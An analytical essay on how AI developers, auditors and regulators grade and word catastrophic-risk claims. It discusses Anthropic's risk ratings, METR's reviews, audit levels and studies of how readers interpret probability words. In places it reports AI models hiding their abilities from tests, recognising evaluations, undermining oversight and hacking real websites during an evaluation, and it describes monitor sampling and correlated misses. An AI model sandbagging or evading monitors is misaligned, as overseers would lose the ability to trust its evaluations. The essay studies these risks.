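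Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain such inputs. They had 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play experts in 40 roles and revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. They then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was valid. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 percent. The eighth was 19 percent, for the defeater that a model would scheme to hide its abilities despite fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task.

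If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them was valid would be about 0.03 percent. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would remove or reduce most of them. The estimates varied little when they repeated the exercise, but this shows only that the procedure is consistent, not that the estimates are accurate, because fifty copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

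The inputs are hard to justify because some are forecasts with no track record. To judge the shutdown claim, an expert has to predict whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. The developer must also assess the risk from any remaining doubt about monitoring, which is difficult because nobody can describe the novel attacks that monitoring might miss.

The arithmetic also gives developers a lower score for stating more of their assumptions, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider the corrections ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute scores, and recommend using scores to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help.

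Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, which Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of these methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues still recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0, because looking for doubts improves a safety case even when the final number is not credible.

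### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies. A level expresses how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the system is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical audit | Example of what auditors could establish | What they still assume |
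|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system through its interface | Tests revealed no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors |
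| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no large training run | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it has tried to cheat | Nobody is using an unknown method of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

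The levels are defined mainly by the depth of the audit, but a deeper audit does not always bring more confidence. If testers get past the safeguards within an hour, auditors can firmly conclude after even a short audit that the safeguards are inadequate. In the release example, by contrast, AAL-3 auditors could check every test log and training run and still be unable to choose between models B and C, because there may be no known way to tell whether the system behaves differently in tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques would remain a source of uncertainty at AAL-3.

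They also write that an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". That is a reasonable aim for a conclusion about the company's conduct, such as whether it hid a training run, but much harder to achieve for the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The level is informative only alongside the finding it applies to, so a company that advertises a "high-assurance audit" without the finding could lead people to think that its system is safe.

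### Grading evidence by rule

GRADE, the medical system that the IPCC's background paper drew on, has explicit rules for assigning grades. Reviewers use it to rate the evidence about one outcome of a treatment, such as whether a drug reduces deaths, as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from it.

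Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high grade, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the grade by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, in any of five areas. They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the known biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. They record a reason for each change.

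A regulator could adapt these rules to a claim that an AI system cannot help a novice carry out a particular attack. Evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns novices to attempt the tasks with or without the system might start with a grade of high, while evidence from automated tests on substitute tasks might start at low. The first five rows of the table adapt GRADE's reasons for lowering a grade, and the sixth is specific to AI.

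| Reason to lower the grade | Example in a capability test |
|---|---|
| Bias | The developer chose the tasks after seeing which ones the system failed |
| Inconsistency | The system fails one set of tasks but passes a similar set |
| Indirectness | The tasks or participants differ from real attacks or attackers |
| Imprecision | There were few trials, or the score is close to the limit |
| Selective reporting | The developer left some test runs out of its report |
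| Weak elicitation | Testers did not give the system useful tools or extra training, or it showed signs of recognising the test |

Reviewers could raise the grade by one level if an independent team gave the system tools and extra training and the system still scored far below the limit. The row on imprecision would apply the institute's advice that confidence should be lower near a threshold.

Suppose the company in the release example runs a randomised experiment with novices. The evidence starts with a grade of high. Reviewers lower it to medium because the participants are paid volunteers, who may be less determined than criminals, and then to low because the system shows signs of recognising the test. A reviewer who shares model C's assumptions might take off two levels for test recognition, making the grade very low. The rules do not settle that disagreement, but the board can see that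 the reviewers differ on only one entry.

The starting grades would be harder to defend than in medicine, where randomised trials have often overturned the results of observational studies. Nobody has compared many capability tests with what attackers later achieved. The grades would also need an expiry date, because people may find better ways to draw out a system's abilities after its release.

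Feakins and colleagues raise a broader objection that would apply to any grade based only on tests of a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing only one step among many, while frontier AI developers tend to justify a release by their failure to find problems at the end. Grading rules could partly meet this objection by also counting decisions made during training, such as removing material about dangerous weapons. But developers cannot yet predict a model's abilities from its design the way engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behaviour, so tests will probably have to count for more in AI than in aviation.

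The York researchers also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Publishing the grading rules before testing begins would give some protection, especially if someone outside the company applied them.

### A strong argument with one weak assumption

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true. The developer is 99 percent confident in nine of them and 60 percent confident in the tenth, which is that the tests capture the system's real abilities. The average confidence is about 95 percent, which sounds like a high grade. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 55 percent. Perfect evidence for the other nine would raise that probability only to 60 percent.

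Counting defeaters would hide this weakness, because 9|10 looks nearly complete. The adapted GRADE rules might also be too lenient, because they take off at most two levels for weak elicitation, while a test result may be almost worthless if the system is hiding what it can do. Assurance 2.0 is stricter and treats the whole conclusion as unsupported while a doubt this large is unresolved.

The developer could show the weakness by grading the assumption separately. It might report high confidence that the risk is below the threshold if the tests capture the system's abilities, and low confidence that they do. If it graded the whole case "medium" instead, the board would not know that nearly all the doubt comes from this assumption, or that more work on the other nine claims would be wasted.

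An assumption can be strong even without evidence. Goemans and colleagues leave several of their completeness claims unsupported. One is that conventional and novel attacks together include every possible attack, which is true by definition. Another is that they have identified all the main reasons why a test might understate a system's abilities. That claim could easily be false, and if it is, the inability argument could fail too. A reviewer has to consider both how plausible it is that an assumption is wrong and how much of the case would still hold if it were.

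### Joining several medium grades

A conclusion that depends on four medium-grade claims can deserve a grade lower than medium. If "medium" means 80 percent confidence in each claim, and the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 41 percent.

| How the four claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All four must be true, and their errors never coincide | 20% |
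| All four must be true, and they are independent | 41% |
| All four must be true, and they are always right or wrong together | 80% |
| Any one is enough, and they are independent | 99.8% |

Confidence stays at 80 percent only in the third case. When a treatment has several outcomes, GRADE reviewers use the lowest grade among those critical to the decision as the overall grade. If a safety case needs every claim to be true, the grade for its conclusion can be no higher than the lowest grade among the claims, and may need to be lower.

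Buhl and colleagues draw on the last row to suggest, more hopefully, that a developer might build a decent safety case from several flawed arguments if they are independent. But independence is hard to achieve. If all four arguments assume that the system does not hide its abilities, and there is a 20 percent chance that it does, confidence based on them cannot exceed 80 percent. The AI Security Institute expects that arguments based on safeguards will usually still depend on some claims about inability. A company therefore cannot treat its inability and safeguards arguments as independent reasons to believe that its system is safe.

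The same question arises when evaluators grade safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results for different parts of a company's defences. If an attacker has to get past every safeguard, a strong one can make up for a weak one. But if the company sells the same model through several channels, the attacker can choose the least protected one. GovAI recommends reporting results separately for each major way a company deploys a model, which would keep an average from hiding a weak channel.

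If a conclusion depends on several claims all being true, a regulator could cap its grade at that of the weakest claim, and set it one level lower if several claims share that lowest grade. The developer could avoid this further drop by showing that those claims would tend to fail together. The one-level drop is a convention, but a regulator could apply it consistently to every company.

Suppose the case for limited release needs three claims: that the tests capture the system's abilities, that vetting customers cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was, and that the teams haven't missed any important route to catastrophe. If the company has medium confidence in each and cannot show that the claims would fail together, its overall grade under this rule is low.

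## How developers word risk in published safety reports

Frontier AI developers publish graded statements about risk, mostly in ordinary words without a published scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the overall risk from its systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report whether a system has reached a defined level of capability.

### Anthropic's ratings

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first of these ratings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered harmful actions a model might take on its own. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the ratings to four kinds of catastrophe. The company rated a new model in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and published a second full report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

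| Date | Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Harmful autonomous actions | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
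| April 2026 | Misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The executive summary of the February report gives no probability for any rating. The April rating is a comparison, so readers learn the direction of the change but not its size. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, explains "very low" in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as meaning that the models do not pose "a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. It does not define "significant". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

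Anthropic does use a number for the size of the harm. In February it was concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more. This is a proportional increase, with no baseline likelihood given. A 50 percent increase would add one percentage point to a 2 percent likelihood and ten points to a 20 percent likelihood.

The same report distinguishes two meanings of risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company with many equally capable rivals could have a low marginal risk and a high absolute risk, so readers need to know which one is being described as "low".

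### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI grades its models by capability. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The level above is "Critical". Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds that leave time to respond before a model reaches those levels. In its 2025 model reports, it stated which levels or thresholds a model had reached.

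Unlike Anthropic's "low", these terms have published definitions, but like other capability thresholds, they do not include a probability of harm. A model with "High" capability could pose little risk with good safeguards. The definitions also require judgment, since two evaluators can disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

### The claim about misalignment in July 2026

Anthropic's August report covers its models as they stood on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal system called Model 2. Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for the model. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment was low.

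The reasoning behind this rating is more explicit than the rating itself. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three types of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies together the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then argues for a verbal grade for most of these factors.

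| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, graded together with harm | Low, graded together with probability | Low |

Multiplying "high" by "low" and "low" requires giving each word a numerical value. If "low" means one in ten, the first row gives at most a hundredth of the unit used to measure harm, or at most a millionth if "low" means one in a thousand. Readers can see from the formula which judgments matter, but the final grade is still a separate judgment.

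Some of the grades also combine several weaker ones. Anthropic calls unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" based on four arguments, two of which make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". This can be sound reasoning. For example, suppose each of the two stronger arguments alone would lower the probability from 50 percent to 20 percent, and each of the two weaker ones alone would lower it from 50 percent to 35 percent. If the arguments are independent, all four together would lower it from 50 percent to about 1.8 percent.

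But the argument also relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is false, and that the four arguments would then be worthless. The probability of misalignment would be 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 50, or about 6.6 percent. That is still "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but more than three times the original 1.8 percent.

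The claim that safeguards would probably prevent harm has a similar difficulty. Anthropic argues that a model would have to attempt something harmful many times, that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then respond. One of its monitors checks a quarter of the potentially consequential exchanges in the company's most common coding tools. If that monitor detected every harmful attempt in its sample, and each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of being sampled, it would catch at least one of ten attempts about 94 percent of the time.

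Misses can be correlated. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents where they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Repetition did not expose the problem sooner because nobody was looking for that kind of failure.

Anthropic thought its claims together would still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The caution is sensible, but the rating now reflects both the estimated risk and the company's doubt about the estimate, so a reader who sees only the move from "very low" to "low" cannot tell which changed. Mowshowitz adds that the overall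 risk could not have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rated one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

Elsewhere in the same report, the company separated the two. Axios quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

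### METR's review

METR published its assessment of the misalignment claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

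These judgments are consistent, because a misaligned model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. It is also possible to agree with a conclusion while learning little from the argument for it. Suppose a reviewer already thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's method would always yield a rating of "low" in that case. If the method would also yield "low" nine times out of ten when the risk was higher, the published rating raises the reviewer's probability only to

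0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

If the method gave a "low" rating in only one of ten cases where the risk was not low, the same rating would raise the reader's probability that the risk is low to about 0.98. METR's doubt about detection is therefore a doubt about how much the rating should change an informed reader's belief.

The three alternatives to a point probability would record METR's position differently. Neither METR nor Anthropic attached a number to "low", so the table uses an invented definition, a yearly probability of catastrophe below 1 percent. The other figures and the grades are also invented.

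| Form | Level of risk | Support for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC wording | Exceptionally unlikely | Low confidence, because the evidence is limited |
| Probability interval | Best guess of 0.3 percent | Range of 0.05 to 4 percent, so the upper end is not "low" |
| Confidence grades | Below 1 percent | Medium that limited capabilities keep it there; low that safeguards would; low that the method would reveal a higher risk |

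The IPCC wording is the shortest, but on a strict reading of the IPCC's rules, METR would have to drop "exceptionally unlikely" because its confidence is low, and its best guess would be lost. The interval keeps the best guess and shows where METR and Anthropic differ. Anthropic might give the same best guess of 0.3 percent with a range of 0.05 to 0.8 percent, and the two would then disagree only about the upper end.

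The grades are the most useful here because they show why METR agreed. If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, the conclusion no longer holds once they improve, whereas a conclusion based on good safeguards might last longer. A board that read only "low risk, and METR agrees" could easily apply the rating to the next model.

Readers also need to know how closely METR looked, which the AI Assurance Levels for audits would indicate. Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback but kept its conclusions.

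### "We could not rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. The protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

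Under the threshold test, "we could not rule it out" means that the upper bound is not below the threshold, whatever the best estimate is. In the release example, the upper bound is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.001, so the company cannot rule out an excessive risk. That would be true whether everyone thought model A's figure of 0.0002 was by far the most plausible or favoured model C's.

Suppose, as before, that a year of full release is worth 1 and a catastrophe does harm of 1,000. Extra safeguards would cost 0.05 and remove nine-tenths of the risk. The expected harm they prevent is 900p, which is 0.18 under model A and 4.5 under model C. The safeguards are worth their cost at every probability in the range, so the board can adopt them without choosing a probability or weighting the models. If the safeguards cost 0.4, they would be worthwhile under models B and C but not A, and the board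 would again need one of the decision rules.

The phrase also gives developers an incentive to test well. When a company must add safeguards unless it can rule out a danger, poor tests make release more expensive and better tests may save money. If it had to add safeguards only when it had proof of danger, it could avoid the expense by not testing.

However, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable when ruling something out. No finite set of tests excludes every possibility, so requiring certainty would trigger the precautions for every model. The phrase "could not rule out" also becomes less informative once a model gets nearly every test question right, because its developer will use the phrase whether the model is just short of the dangerous level or far past it.

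The wording also does not determine which precaution is appropriate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections, whereas OpenAI, according to Axios, was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer that adds safeguards also needs a positive claim that they work. Anthropic had adopted classifiers for bioweapons requests, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

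Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", gives a best estimate and a warning, but no upper bound on the risk. A developer that gave both a best estimate and an upper bound would tell a regulator how dangerous it thinks the model is and how dangerous the model might be.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating how developers express risk. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may do so in numbers, words or both. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of financial damage, but the code does not define "unlikely".

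Signatories must build safety margins into their risk tiers that allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards, including the chance that testers failed to draw out a model's full abilities. In their report to the EU's AI Office, they must also justify their decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Describing such conditions would have suited the misalignment claim well, because it clearly depended on the models staying limited.

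California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It defines a catastrophe partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it sets no probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic also quantified the harm in February but described its likelihood only in words.

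The California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This prohibition could affect developers' wording more than any reporting duty does. If a developer called a risk "low" without defining the term, a court could hardly find the statement false, though it might find it misleading if the developer had withheld evidence of serious danger. A published probability range would give the court more to examine, so a developer's lawyers might prefer "low".

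New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these duties sets a common scale for likelihood or confidence.

Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents, so "very low" in one document may not concern the same harm as a statement in another. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

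### Undefined words and invented numbers

If a developer calls a risk "low" without defining the word, the claim is almost impossible to prove wrong. A numerical estimate would be only somewhat easier to test, because a year without a catastrophe is almost as likely under one low estimate as under another. A catastrophe would strongly support critics who had estimated a higher risk, but the correction would come too late to prevent it.

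Definitions are more useful for checking one rating against another. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its February rating from "very low" to "low" after it discovered the gap in its bioweapons classifiers. A company can therefore admit a mistake even when its risk terms are undefined. But without definitions, no outsider could work out whether the gap justified a change of one grade, two or none.

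More definite risk claims allow more precise disagreement, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models automating research as "very low", and METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this. By August, Anthropic had an early-warning threshold, defined as AI automation doubling the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic thought its models had not crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, a disagreement that further measurements could settle.

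The argument against requiring numbers is that developers would make them up. If a regulator required a yearly probability below 0.001, the company in the release example could submit only the geometric mean of its three estimates, 0.00093. On an official form, the figure would seem more authoritative than the evidence justifies. This is a serious objection to requiring a single probability of catastrophe, but not to requiring numbers for things that developers can count, some of which Anthropic already publishes. Model 2 solved 62.8 percent of a test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's own research, and the company thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

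Undefined words are the more pressing of the two dangers because developers already use them and a rule could reduce the problem without requiring a probability. A regulator could let developers keep their own terms if they described reference cases for each. Anthropic begins to do this in its February report. It calls sabotage on the scale it worries about "very unlikely" if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

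Outsiders can ask which of these cases a company now resembles. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. If so, Anthropic has moved towards the second case. A developer that still rated the risk "low" after such a change would have to name what had offset it, and an auditor could check whether that offset was in place.

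## How readers interpret words, ranges and grades

Readers often interpret the words in a risk report differently than its authors intended, even when the report defines them. The main experiments on this use sentences about climate change, intelligence and medicine, so they apply to AI safety claims only by analogy.

Readers can take "low", the word Anthropic chose for its August rating, to mean a much higher probability than the writer intends. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites a health authority's recommendation to call a medical risk "low" only if it is below 0.01 percent. Students and doctors took "low risk" to mean about 5 to 10 percent, at least 500 times that threshold.

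### Words and their official bands

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from an American university community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind and the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's full numerical range beside every term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

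When the sentence gave no numbers, 53 percent of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's band, compared with 41 percent when it did. Most of the errors were towards the middle of the scale. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as at most 10 percent, but the median reading was 33 percent without numbers and 17 percent with them. The median for "unlikely" without numbers was also 33 percent, so adding "very" did not lower the median. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent.

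Some of this confusion could have come from the wording of the sentences, because Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of them to get enough uses of "unlikely", leaving some with double negatives. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences kept their original wording.

Budescu's group repeated the experiment in 2012 with a representative sample of Americans, and in 2014 with 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the 2014 study collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and that the public in every sample read the statements as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC authors intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American intelligence scale on 924 members of the public, about half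 of them Australian. They compared words alone, a link to a table, a pop-up definition, and numbers in brackets after the word.

The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell within the official band.

| Year | Readers | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 223 people at an American university | 47% | 59% |
| 2012 | Representative sample of Americans | 19–21% | 30% |
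| 2014 | 25 samples in 17 languages | 27% | 40% |
| 2019 | 924 members of the public | 59–65% | 82% |

Numbers helped every time, but in 2012 and 2014 most estimates still fell outside the band. The higher scores in 2019 are probably due in part to the American scale. Its bands do not overlap, and its range for "very unlikely", 5 to 20 percent, is closer to what people take the phrase to mean than the IPCC's 0 to 10 percent.

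A separate table of definitions helped little, mainly because readers often did not look at it. In the 2014 study, readers clicked on the link to the table only about one time in eight. In the 2019 study, just under half of the readers given a link ever opened it. A company that defines its terms at the front of a forty-page release document should expect many readers to miss the definitions. A person or language model summarising the document may also leave out the numbers in brackets, the one format that clearly helped.

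Wintle and colleagues' main measure was stricter than the one in the table. They compared the whole range a reader gave with the official band, and found an average overlap of 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent with numbers in brackets. Readers score lower on this measure for being precise. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 to 15 percent is within the official band of 5 to 20 percent, but gets an overlap of only a third. Mandel and Irwin (2021) rescored the data without this penalty in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. Agreement was higher in all four formats, but numbers in brackets still did best.

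Readers also interpret a forecast differently depending on whether the word or the number comes first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people named outcomes that fitted an uncertain forecast. When the forecast used "unlikely", or "unlikely" followed by "20% chance", people tended to choose outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "almost never". When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. An author who uses both should therefore put the number first, as in "20% (unlikely)".

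Another remedy is to fit the definitions to the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used the answers of more than 300 Americans to set new probability bands for four terms, and checked the bands against how British and Australian readers interpreted IPCC sentences. With the better of their two methods, "very unlikely" became 0 to 15 percent and "very likely" 75 to 100 percent. The share of British estimates inside the right band rose from 27 to 50 percent, and the Australian share from 25 to 45 percent.

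Some of that gain is automatic, because a wider band includes more answers. The new "very likely" covers 25 points of the scale, compared with 10 in the IPCC's version. The change would also make the scale worse for catastrophic risks. In the release example, the board needs to know whether a risk is above or below 0.1 percent, and a "very unlikely" that extends to 15 percent is even less useful for that than one that stops at 10 percent.

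Experts also interpret probability words inconsistently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a recent Scottish study, 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "very likely" to mean anything from 28 to 90 percent. Their average was 72 percent, the same as for 112 people who use the forecasts. Ho and colleagues tested 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts and found that their interpretations did not match the official American and British scales.

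### Rare and severe harms

The closest evidence on probabilities as small as those in the release example comes from medicine. In European medicine leaflets, "rare" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a recent systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18 percent on average, compared with 2.1 percent among those who saw the numerical equivalent.

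The number removed most of the error, but 2.1 percent is still more than twenty times the top of the official band. If the public read AI risks the same way, many people would interpret a company's published yearly probability of 0.05 percent as well above its 0.1 percent threshold. In another experiment in the review, with 187 participants, absolute frequencies led to more accurate estimates than words for two of four side effects. The company might therefore do better to write "2 in 10,000 per year" for model A and "50 in 10,000" for model C, which would also make the two easy to compare.

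A label affects readers even when a number is printed beside it. Teigen describes a study in which people found complications that affected 2 in 1,000 patients more disturbing under the label "high risk" than under "low risk". A developer that prints a probability beside its own "low" label would still be influencing how readers judge the risk.

Words can also imply a recommendation. In one of Teigen's experiments, a patient was considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Other people had taken both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. Participants who saw only a number were more divided, with 58 percent in favour. Similarly, a company's board could decide differently if told there is "some possibility" that new safeguards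 will hold than if told this is "quite uncertain", even if the company's estimate is the same.

Readers also agree less about what negative phrases mean. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "very likely". Readers might agree more about "the risk will very likely stay below the threshold" than about "the risk is very unlikely to exceed it". But the first version sounds more reassuring, which is a reason for a regulator, rather than the company, to choose the wording.

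When an outcome is severe, readers may suspect that a speaker is softening bad news. Teigen cites evidence that doctors say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally are misled. A developer that calls the risk of a catastrophe "low" will have both kinds of reader, and correcting for one will mislead the other.

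Teigen also lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too indeterminate to be useful. Developers have used almost the same words to explain why they added safeguards. A reader who does not know which threshold the developers had in mind could take the phrase to mean almost any probability.

Readers' prior beliefs also affect how they interpret statements, at least on contested subjects. In the IPCC studies, interpretations varied with readers' ideology and their views on climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' political orientation and their best estimates for sentences from intelligence reports. Disputes about AI catastrophe may come to resemble those about climate change, since many people already have firm opinions about whether the danger is real.

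### Confidence and likelihood

National security officials have long argued about how to separate the probability of a claim from the confidence behind it. In spring 2011, American analysts and officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that the president found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Vague wording did not cause the confusion, since everyone had given a number.

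Friedman and Zeckhauser later tested whether people can tell the two ideas apart in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017). They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. For their survey experiments, 223 national security officials volunteered. In the first experiment, which recruited participants through the National War College, each part separately influenced how officials judged high-stakes decisions. In the second, untrained people recruited online could consistently distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts.

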